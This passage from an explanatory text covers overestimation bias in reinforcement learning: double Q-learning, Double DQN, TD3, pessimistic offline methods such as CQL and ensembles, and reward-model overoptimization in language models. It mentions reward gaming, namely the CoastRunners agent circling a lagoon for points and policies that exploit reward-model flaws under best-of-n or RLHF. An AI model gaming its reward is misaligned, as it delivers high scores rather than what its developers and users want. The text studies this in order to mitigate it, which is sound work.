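Suppose the two channels are worth 1,000 and 900 points, and the agent's estimates from all its data have normal errors with a standard deviation of 100. The higher estimate averages 1,020, which is 20 points too high. Splitting the data raises the standard deviation in each half to 141. When the agent uses set 1 to choose a channel, it chooses the worse one 31% of the time, so the double estimate averages 969, which is 31 points too low. If both channels were worth 1,000, the ordinary estimate would average 1,056 and the double estimate exactly 1,000.

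*Double Q-learning* puts this into the update rule. The agent keeps two tables of estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and flips a coin at each step to decide which one to update. If the coin picks $Q_1$, the agent moves that table's estimate toward

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_2(s', a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a'),$$

where arg max stands for the action with the highest estimate. If the coin picks $Q_2$, the tables swap roles. To decide what to do, the agent can use the average of the two. In the lottery example, $Q_1$ still selects an action that happened to pay well, but $Q_2$ values it at about −0.1 on average, and the bias has almost no effect on the agent's choices. In roulette, the estimates approached the correct values much more quickly.

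Van Hasselt also tested both algorithms on a small grid where each step before the goal gives a reward of either −12 or +10, with equal probability. Double Q-learning received much higher rewards. But after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer than Q-learning's to the true value of about 0.36. An agent can act well with inaccurate values as long as they rank the actions correctly.

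He considered estimating the bias and subtracting it, which would be closer to the Bayesian correction. But the size of the bias depends on the number of actions and on the distributions of rewards and transitions, which the agent doesn't know. The double estimator needs neither this information nor a prior, though each of its estimates learns from only half the data.

### Double DQN on Atari games

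In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from screen images. DQN trains a neural network, the *online network*, and keeps a frozen copy of it, the *target network*, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps. The target network supplies the training targets, so they don't shift with every update.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, realized that the target network could serve as a ready-made second estimator. In their version, Double DQN, the online network (with parameters $\theta$) chooses the next action and the target network (with parameters $\theta^-$) values it:

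$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big).$$

They also showed that the problem doesn't depend on random noise. Suppose all *m* actions in a state are equally good, and the errors in their estimates average zero across the actions and have a mean square of *C*. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With five actions and a root-mean-square error of 100 points, the highest estimate is at least 50 points too high. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution.

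Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a curve for each of ten actions to the exact values at a few sampled states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was still above the true value. More flexible curves passed exactly through the samples but strayed further between them, which increased the overestimates. A large neural network can therefore overestimate values even when it is trained on clean data.

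In their main experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN and Double DQN on 49 Atari games, for 200 million frames per game. Both agents used the network and settings DeepMind had chosen for DQN, and they differed only in the target. To measure overestimation, the researchers compared each agent's value estimates with the discounted returns its best policy actually earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. Its designers had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so unusually large rewards cannot have been the cause.

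In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's estimates grew so much that the researchers had to plot them on a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the estimates took off. Double DQN learned much more stably. The table gives scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player:

| Test | DQN, median | Double DQN, median | DQN, mean | Double DQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
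| Up to 5 minutes of play, usual start | 93.5% | 114.7% | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Up to 30 minutes, starting from positions a human expert had reached | 47.5% | 88.4% | 122.0% | 273.1% |

With settings adjusted for Double DQN, the median score in the longer test rose to 116.7%. These scores are old, but they are still useful evidence because the experiments showed that changing one term in the target improved both the estimates and the play.

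The improvement varied widely between games. In the shorter test, the score rose from 233% to 617% on Road Runner but fell from 63% to 21% on Centipede. DQN played Pong perfectly even though its value estimates were slightly too high. Overestimation doesn't change an agent's behavior if all its estimates are too high by the same amount, because their order stays the same.

### Taking the lower of two estimates

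A robot choosing how hard to turn each joint has infinitely many actions, so it can't compare them one by one. *Actor-critic* methods train one network, the actor, to output an action and another, the critic, to estimate its value. Learning then adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that under mild assumptions this adjustment produces overestimates even without an explicit maximum over actions, because it favors actions that the critic rates too highly. They also found a clear upward bias in a leading method of the time when they trained it on two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops.

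Double DQN's remedy did little to help. An actor changes slowly, so the current network and its older copy give nearly the same values, and the copy repeats the error it is supposed to correct. Training two actor-critic pairs worked better but didn't eliminate the bias. The critics weren't fully independent, since they learned from the same stored experience and each was used to compute the other's targets. In some states the second critic's value was even higher than the first's, so using it increased the overestimate.

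Fujimoto and colleagues therefore took the lower of the two values. Their algorithm, TD3, uses the target

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big),$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the actor's choice in the next state and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are slowly updated copies of the critics. If the critics value the boat's next move at 1,080 and 1,010, the target uses 1,010. If they value it at 1,080 and 1,150, it uses 1,080. Since learning adjusts the actor to score well with the first critic, that critic's value is usually too high already, and the minimum prevents the second critic from raising it further.

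The rule can easily produce estimates that are too low. If the two critics had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 100 and no other bias, the lower estimate would average 56 points below the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because underestimates spread less than overestimates. The actor moves toward overestimated actions, and later updates spread their inflated values to earlier states. Because the actor avoids underestimated actions, those errors mostly don't spread. The minimum also falls further below the true value when the critics' errors vary more, so the agent learns to prefer states whose values it can estimate reliably. Taking the minimum is a mild form of pessimism, and stronger forms matter most when the agent can't collect new data.

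TD3 also adds a little random noise to the actions in its targets, so that similar actions get similar values. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis whose methods build on TD3, explains that a policy can otherwise overfit to peaks in the value function. The noise flattens a narrow peak, where one precise action looks far better than its neighbors, but leaves a broad region of high values largely intact. Whether a high estimate survives therefore depends on the values around it as well as its size. The noise would also lower the estimate for an action that really was much better than its neighbors but required great precision.

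### When less bias does not mean better play

Double DQN only partly separates choosing actions from valuing them, because its second estimator is an old copy of the first. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) returned to the 2010 design and trained two sets of Q-values, using each to supply the values for the other's targets. They ran each algorithm five times on 57 Atari games. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Deep Double Q-learning overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and outscored it in 47.

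Nagarajan and colleagues also varied how much of the network the two estimators shared. The scores in the table are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results and so limit the influence of a few extreme games:

| What the two estimators share | Bias in the estimates | Score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All layers except the last | Usually some overestimation | 31% higher |
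| Only the layers that process the image | Lower, often underestimation | 32% higher |
| No layers | Lowest, often underestimation | 23% higher |

The bias fell as the estimators became more independent, as the theory predicts, but the most independent pair had the smallest gain in score. In a further test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each estimator its own store of experience. This reduced overestimation again, but it substantially harmed play when the networks were also separate. Two networks that share nothing must each learn to interpret the screen from fewer examples. Performance therefore depends on more than reducing the bias. Researchers studying Maxmin Q-learning, which lets designers control the direction of the bias, even found tasks where overestimation helps.

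Underestimation can also trap an agent. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the starting state, the agent can stay and earn 1.1 points, or move to the other state and earn 1 point. The other state pays 1 point per step forever. Staying forever is worth 110 and moving is worth 100, so the agent should stay. Each value estimate has a random error of up to 1 point either way, which seems too small to hide a difference of 10.

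The difference is 10 only if the agent already knows that the starting state is worth 110. Suppose its current estimate for that state is 100.162. Staying then appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162, or about 100.26, and leaving appears to be worth 100. Errors of up to 1 point can outweigh a gap of 0.26, so the agent picks the better action only 62% of the time. The average value of its choices is 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100, or about 100.16, so on average the update leaves the wrong estimate unchanged.

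Ren and colleagues call such a value an approximate fixed point. Double Q-learning has three in this example, at 100.162, 101.159 and the correct 110. On average, updates move estimates below 101.159 toward 100.162 and those above it toward 110. Random errors can push the agent out of a wrong fixed point, but it may lose a lot of time there first. Ren and colleagues also found several fixed points for TD3's minimum in a slightly modified example. Their proposed fix adds a lower limit on the estimates, calculated separately from the agent's experience, and improved results on Atari games.

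These wrong fixed points don't lead to disappointment. Ren and colleagues proved that each one equals the true value of some policy that sometimes chooses badly. An agent that picks the better action 62% of the time expects 100.162 points and averages exactly that. Checking its predictions against its returns would reveal no error, even though it is missing almost 10 points. The argument for preferring underestimates has a weakness, since an agent that avoids an undervalued action doesn't collect the data that would correct its value.

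### Where two estimators share an error

All of these repairs depend on a difference between two estimates. Separate samples and separately trained networks differ in their chance errors, so one estimate can be used to check whether the other is too high by chance. The repairs are less useful against extrapolation error, because two critics that learn from the same stored experience have the same gaps in their data and may both overrate the same untried action.

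These corrections offer no protection against a faulty reward. Van Hasselt proved that, with a table of values and unlimited experience of every action, both estimators in double Q-learning converge to the same optimal values. The reward the agent receives defines those values. If that reward is the score in CoastRunners, circling the lagoon will have the highest value under the first estimator, and the second will also give it a higher value than finishing the race. Taking the minimum of the two values does not help, because both are high and both predict the score accurately.

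The boat's agent can still use a second estimator to check its estimate of 50,000 points. If the second estimate is 900, the first was probably too high by chance. If the second is also close to 50,000, chance error is much less likely, but the scoring could still have a bug.

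## Acting on cautious estimates when no new data can be gathered

An agent that can keep playing the boat race can test an estimate of 50,000 points by trying the action. A hospital can't test treatments so freely, but it may have years of records. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on a fixed dataset of past states, actions and rewards, with no chance to collect more. If the agent overestimates an action, no new data can correct the error before the agent is used. Most offline methods therefore use some form of *pessimism*, in which the agent ranks its options by a lower bound on their value instead of by its best estimate.

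### A penalty for thin data

Suppose the records contain 100 tries of action A, with an average reward of 1.0, and a single try of action B, which earned 1.5. Individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, so an average over *n* tries has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. A pessimistic agent scores each action by

$$\text{average reward} - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}},$$

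where *c* sets how cautious it is. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.5, so the agent takes A.

The penalty matters more when there are many actions like B. Suppose the data contain ten of them, each tried once and each really worth 0. About 82% of the time, at least one will have earned more than 1.0, and an agent that picks the highest average will choose a worthless action over A. With *c* = 1 the agent makes this mistake 25% of the time, and with *c* = 2 only 2.5%.

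*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) describes a standard version of the rule in which the penalty also contains the factor $\sqrt{\log(SA/\delta)}$, where *SA* is the number of state-action combinations and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that at least one bound fails. This factor allows for the optimizer's curse, which gets worse with more options. It grows slowly, so at 95% confidence, going from 10 combinations to 1,000 raises the penalty by 37%.

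A lower bound is more cautious than shrinkage. If true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the Bayesian correction reduces B's estimate only from 1.5 to 1.35, so an agent maximizing expected reward should still prefer B. An agent that uses the lower bound gives up some expected reward to limit how badly it can do.

Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how pessimistic an agent needs to be. They point out that with limited data, an agent can reduce the optimism in its estimated maximum only by biasing its evaluations downward. Their method considers every model of the environment that is close enough to the data, and values a policy by its average reward in the worst of them. They proved that, as data accumulate, no less conservative estimate can make it as rare for a policy to earn less than estimated. The method did well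 against leading alternatives on standard test problems, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

### Why the data need to cover only a good policy

Suppose that for every option *i* the estimate $V_i$ is within $b_i$ of the true value $\mu_i$. A pessimistic agent picks the option *c* with the highest lower bound, $V_c - b_c$. For any other option *i*,

$$\mu_c \;\ge\; V_c - b_c \;\ge\; V_i - b_i \;\ge\; \mu_i - 2b_i .$$

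The agent's choice is therefore worth at least as much as any option in the data, minus twice that option's error bound. If the error bounds in the example are 0.1 for A and 1 for B, the agent gets at least A's true value minus 0.2. Adding a thousand untested actions doesn't change this guarantee, provided their error bounds hold.

An agent that picks the highest estimate has a weaker guarantee. The same steps give $\mu_c \ge \mu_i - b_i - b_c$, which includes the uncertainty about the chosen option, and that option could be the least tested one. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, call such agents naive and prove that their worst-case guarantee is good only if the data are informative about every policy. A single large overestimate can lead the agent to a bad choice, whereas underestimates do little harm as long as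 at least one good option is not underestimated.

Buckman and colleagues argue that this worst case is typical. Most tasks have many bad policies and few good ones, and no dataset is large enough to estimate every policy's value accurately. Some policies will look much better than they are, and a policy chosen for its high estimate will probably be bad.

Their experiments on a small grid and four simplified Atari games mostly fit this account. The naive agents did well on data from varied, exploratory play but badly on data from a near-optimal player, whose games rarely show what happens after a mistake. Pessimistic agents could copy a good player and improve somewhat on a more exploratory one. The exception was Freeway, where the pessimistic agent did barely better than copying the data, while the naive one played almost perfectly on data with intermediate levels of exploration.

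The same reasoning extends to sequences of decisions. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss of any learned policy $\hat\pi$, compared with the optimal policy $\pi^*$, into three parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_h E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_h E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} \;+\; \text{optimization error}.$$

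Here $\iota_h$ is the amount by which the value estimate at step *h* is too low, given the agent's estimates for later steps. Spurious correlation measures how far the agent overrates the actions it takes. This is the optimizer's curse spread over many steps, and it tends to be large because the same data determine both the errors and the policy. Intrinsic uncertainty measures how far the agent underrates the optimal policy's actions. The optimization error is never positive if the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

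Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backward:

1. Estimate each action's reward plus the value of the state that follows.
2. Subtract a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, chosen so that with high probability it exceeds the error in that estimate everywhere.
3. Limit the result to the range of returns that are possible from that step on.
4. Take the action with the highest remaining value, and use that value in the step before.

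The penalty makes the spurious correlation zero or negative, and the loss is then at most

$$2\sum_h E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation covers only the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit. If 10,000 recorded laps follow the best route, the bound is small even if nobody has entered the side channels. When the data cover the optimal policy, the loss shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of recorded episodes, so four times as many episodes halve it. Jin and colleagues also proved that, for a class of problems with linear structure, no algorithm can do much better relative to this benchmark.

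Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, place this result on a scale of assumptions about coverage. The strongest is that the data include every action in every reachable state. Yin and Wang assume only that the data include whatever one optimal policy would do, which they consider arguably the weakest assumption that allows accurate learning.

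They also found the usual penalty needlessly large. It is proportional to $H/\sqrt{n}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $n$ is the number of times the data shows an action being tried, even if the action's outcome hardly varies. They replaced it with roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{n} + H/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, estimated from the data. Ignoring constants, with 100 steps, 400 tries and a standard deviation of 2, the penalty drops from 5 to 0.35.

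### Conservative Q-Learning

These penalties depend on counting how often each action was tried in each state, which helps little when the state is a screen image that may never appear twice. A neural network can estimate values for such states, but with extrapolation error. If the network overrates an action that is missing from the data, the new policy will favor that action, bootstrapping will carry the inflated value into the targets for earlier states, and the data will contain no outcome to correct it.

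Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes. In its most common form, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) minimizes

$$\alpha\,E_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - E_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,E\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big].$$

The last term is the ordinary training error. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it lowers the currently highest action estimates. The term after it raises the estimates of actions that appear in the data. Together, they change a highly rated action's estimate little if the action is common in the data, but lower it if the action is rare.

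In the earlier example, 100 tries of A averaged 1.0 and one try of B returned 1.5. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the estimates settle at about 1.02 for A and −0.39 for B. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, they tie at about 1.005.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the average estimate under the agent's policy is a lower bound on that policy's true value, but individual estimates can still be too high. Removing the term that raises the estimates for recorded actions makes every estimate a lower bound, but it also makes the estimates lower than necessary.

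CQL's penalty depends on how often an action appears relative to the others, so it can persist even when data are plentiful. Suppose the dataset grows to 100,000 tries of A and 1,000 of B, with the same averages. B is now almost certainly better, and the counting rule with *c* = 1 scores it at 1.47. CQL with $\alpha$ = 0.1 still scores it at −0.39, because B still makes up only 1% of the data. Kumar and colleagues note that the $\alpha$ needed for a lower bound falls as data accumulate, so someone has to reduce it. Buckman and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw in methods that penalize distance from the recorded behavior, and expected better measures of uncertainty to make such methods obsolete.

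CQL nevertheless brought large gains at the time. Kumar and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a set of recorded data for simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On data that mixed random and expert behavior for a two-legged walking robot, CQL scored 91.1, while the best of the four other methods scored 2.7. When all the data came from one medium-skilled policy, CQL scored 79.2 and an earlier method scored 81.3. CQL had the advantage on mixed data because the agent had to work out which recorded behavior was worth following.

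Kumar and colleagues also trained agents on 1% of the experience that a DQN agent had gathered while learning Atari games. On Q\*bert, CQL scored 14,012, while the better of two competing methods scored 384. With 10% of the data, CQL's advantage shrank, and it fell behind on two of the five games. They also compared predicted values with actual returns. CQL's predictions were below the returns in all three tasks they checked, whereas methods that took the minimum of several networks' predictions tended to overestimate.

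### Ensembles and shared targets

An *ensemble* measures uncertainty more directly, by training several value networks on the same data from different random starting points. Their estimates tend to differ more where the data are sparse. Suppose four networks give A values between 0.98 and 1.01, and give B values of 0.2, 1.1, 2.0 and 2.7. B's average is 1.5, but its standard deviation is 0.94. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves about 0.99 for A and 0.56 for B. Taking the minimum instead gives 0.98 for A and 0.2 for B.

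Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a mistake in how many methods used such ensembles. These methods computed one pessimistic target from all the networks and trained every network toward it, as TD3 does with the lower of its two values. Each network's estimate for a state is then no longer based on its own predictions for later states, so disagreement among the networks doesn't reflect uncertainty about those later states, which a cautious estimate should take into account.

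The penalty for uncertainty can become a bonus. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' analysis, shared targets fix a penalty at each step and then spread it to other states, weighted by how similarly the network treats them. Some weights can be negative, which turns a penalty in one state into a bonus in another. They simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear models, and in 221 of them at least one action received a bonus for being uncertain.

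Their own method, MSG, gives each network its own target and subtracts a multiple of the spread only when it improves the policy. They tested it on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross, using recordings of the robot wandering along arbitrary paths. The agent has to join pieces of different recordings into a route that may appear in none of them. A score of 100 means reaching the goal every time:

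| Maze and dataset | Copying the data | CQL | Implicit Q-Learning (2021) | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.0 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Medium, "play" data | 0.0 | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large, "play" data | 0.0 | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" data | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

These scores are now out of date, but the comparison behind them still matters. Changing two lines of code to give the networks shared targets made the method fail completely on the medium and large mazes, with either 4 or 64 networks. On simpler walking and running tasks, four networks with a shared penalized target did worse than a single network.

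Training with 64 independent networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. Ensembles whose members share most of their layers need less computation, but they were unreliable on the mazes.

Ensembles also work poorly when the data are narrow. If every recording comes from an expert, the networks are never trained on bad actions, and there is little to make their estimates for those actions differ. In such cases, Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes needed to add a CQL-style penalty.

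Recent work has tried to limit how much pessimism hurts performance. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps a conservative penalty but changes the targets. CQL and ordinary Q-learning use only one recorded reward in each target. Kim and Oh use longer stretches of recorded rewards, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the data. Their method consistently and significantly outperformed existing one-step methods on D4RL and reduced excessive pessimism. They also prove that it does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, with near-optimal guarantees.

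### When optimism would have done better

All of this seems to show that caution is the rational response to thin data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, showed that the usual worst-case standard doesn't support that conclusion. They studied agents that make a single choice from fixed data and score each option by

$$\text{average reward} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

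A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic agent, zero gives a naive one, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic agent that prefers poorly tested options. Within a suitable range of $\alpha$, all three are *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, which means no method has a much better worst case. The least tested option limits how well any method can do in the worst case, because it might be the best, which a pessimist would miss, or the worst, which an optimist would choose.

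Suppose the average reward of any option lies between 0 and 1. Option A has averaged 0.2 over 100 tries, and option B earned 0.1 on its only try. A pessimistic agent that subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the average of an option tried $n$ times scores A at 0.1 and B at −0.9, so it stays with A, a poor option. An optimistic agent that adds $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead picks B. A Bayesian agent that believed options are worth 0.5 on average would also pick B, since shrinkage pulls estimates toward 0.5 and has more effect on B, which has been tried only once.

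The choice between pessimism and optimism therefore depends on what the data are likely to contain. Pessimism works well if whoever collected the data tried at least one good option many times, while optimism works well if they tested all the bad options thoroughly and neglected a good one. With two options, Xiao and colleagues found that each approach was best in half of the cases. With many options, and a random subset of them well tested, pessimism was best in almost all cases, because it works well as long as one of the well-tested options is good. This is a good reason to be pessimistic with records of competent doctors or drivers, but a weaker one if the people who made the records were all following the same bad practice.

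Xiao and colleagues also proved that no method comes within a constant factor of the best achievable result on every problem, because any method that does well on one problem does arbitrarily worse than it could have on another. They could single out pessimism only by giving more weight to losses on problems where the best option's value is easy to estimate. By that standard, pessimism is nearly optimal and the other two approaches are not. Jin and colleagues likewise measured loss against uncertainty about the optimal policy in their optimality result. Both results favor pessimism because their standards emphasize good performance when the data contain a good example to follow.

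### Setting the penalty without testing

Even where pessimism is right in principle, someone has to choose its strength, *c*. The earlier example of A and B shows why if we add an action C, which averaged 0.5 over 10,000 tries. If *c* is below about 0.56, the agent takes B because of one lucky try. If *c* is above about 5.6, it takes C, which is clearly worse than A but extremely well tested. The agent correctly chooses A for values in between, a tenfold range, but that range would be different with other data.

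Buckman and colleagues point out that offline learning rules out testing several penalties to see which works best, because the test requires running the trained agents in the environment. Benchmark experiments can run such tests in a simulator. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried two strengths of ensemble penalty and four weights for the added CQL term on each of the harder mazes, and reported results for the best combination. The best choices for 64 networks ranged from a penalty of four standard deviations with a full-weight CQL term to one of eight with no CQL term. A hospital would have to choose without these tests, so it shouldn't expect the benchmark scores to carry over.

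Theoretical formulas show how a penalty should shrink as data accumulate, but their constants usually make estimates too cautious, and they hold only if the designer knows how noisy the rewards are. If the designer is wrong about the noise, the lower bound may be too high. Suppose the boat's records contain one try that returned 50,000 points because of a scoring bug, and the designer believes that returns vary by 100. Even at *c* = 2, the penalty is only 200 points, so the action scores 49,800 and ranks above all others. Even if the designer knew the highest possible return and capped estimates there, as Jin and colleagues' algorithm does, the action would still rank above every ordinary route.

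### A wrong reward with plenty of data

The penalty grows as data gets scarcer, but a high value by itself doesn't increase it. This makes pessimism a poor defense against an incorrect reward that is well represented in the data. Suppose the records of the boat race contain 10,000 runs that circle the lagoon, averaging 1,200 points, and 100 that finish the race, averaging 1,000. Scores in each group have a standard deviation of 200 points. With *c* = 1, the penalty is 2 points for the lagoon and 20 for finishing. The lagoon's lead grows from 200 points to 218, so pessimism strengthens the agent's preference for the behavior its designers don't want.

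The neural-network methods have the same weakness. The networks in an ensemble will agree about the lagoon, just as the two estimators in double Q-learning do. CQL pushes up the estimates of actions that are common in the data, and those now include circling. The guarantees still hold, but only for the observed reward.

Pessimism does help against an exploit that nobody has recorded. If no player ever found the lagoon, the agent has no data on circling there and will tend to avoid it along with everything else it hasn't seen. It will avoid an undiscovered shortcut to the finish for the same reason.

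## Caution toward learned reward models in language models

In the boat race, a fixed program computes the reward. Nobody can write such a program for "a good answer to this question", so developers of language models often train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model's scores *r* so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

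$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_2)-r(y_1))}}.$$

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points means 95%.

The language model is the agent, and its policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) changes that policy so that its answers score higher on a reward model. *Best-of-n sampling* does not change the policy. The language model writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In both cases the reward model is a network fitted to limited data, so the observed reward itself can contain chance error and extrapolation error.

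### What the best of n answers contains

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. By the shrinkage formula, a high score is on average half quality and half error. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will have an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. The score overstates the answer's quality, but picking the highest scorer from more candidates still gives better answers on average.

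Now add a flaw. One answer in 1,000 contains something that makes the reward model give it 8 points, although its quality is 0, the same as an average answer's. The table shows what best-of-*n* selects:

| Candidates | Score, no flaw | Quality, no flaw | Score, with flaw | Quality, with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.23 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | 0.84 |
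| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.00 | 0.00 |

With 10 candidates, the flaw rarely appears. With 1,000, it appears 63% of the time, and best-of-*n* selects the affected answer whenever it does. With 10,000, the user would do just as well with a random answer. A score of 8 should raise suspicion, since an ordinary answer would reach it about once in 130 million tries, but best-of-*n* selects the highest score however implausible it is. Researchers call this *reward model overoptimization*, where further optimization raises the score but lowers the quality.

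### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring true quality takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

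To measure how far optimization had moved the policy $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_0$, they used the *KL divergence*:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy favors answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-*n* they calculated it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for 1,000 candidates and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

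$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage, and each method has its own values. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at 32 candidates, the whole gain would disappear by about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it successfully at up to 60,000.

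Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline in gold score, because quality would then keep rising with the proxy score, as in the "no flaw" columns above. Heavy-tailed noise could explain it, but Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

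These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now old. Comparing proxies with a gold model also can't reveal errors they share, or ways the gold model's judgments differ from what people want. But the basic pattern has held up, and overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score.

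Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their idealized model, a developer has *M* comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most *K*. The gain in quality then can't exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. They also proved that a well-designed method can get within a constant factor of this limit. Once *K* exceeds $\log(pM)$, more optimization can't help, because the data contain too little information about which answers are best.

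They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), although $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990) and a straight line in *M* fitted badly (0.571). The returns to data are therefore very low. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only about 40%. Ten times as much data justifies raising *K* by about 2.3, which in best-of-*n* means about ten times as many candidates.

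### Asking several reward models

A developer can train several reward models and distrust answers on which the models disagree, as pessimistic agents do with an ensemble of value networks. The developer can use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their average.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate the frequent disagreement among human annotators. In best-of-*n* with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles finished about 30% above the average single model with clean labels and up to about 75% above it with noisy ones. With noisy labels, plain averaging still overoptimized, but the two cautious rules did not.

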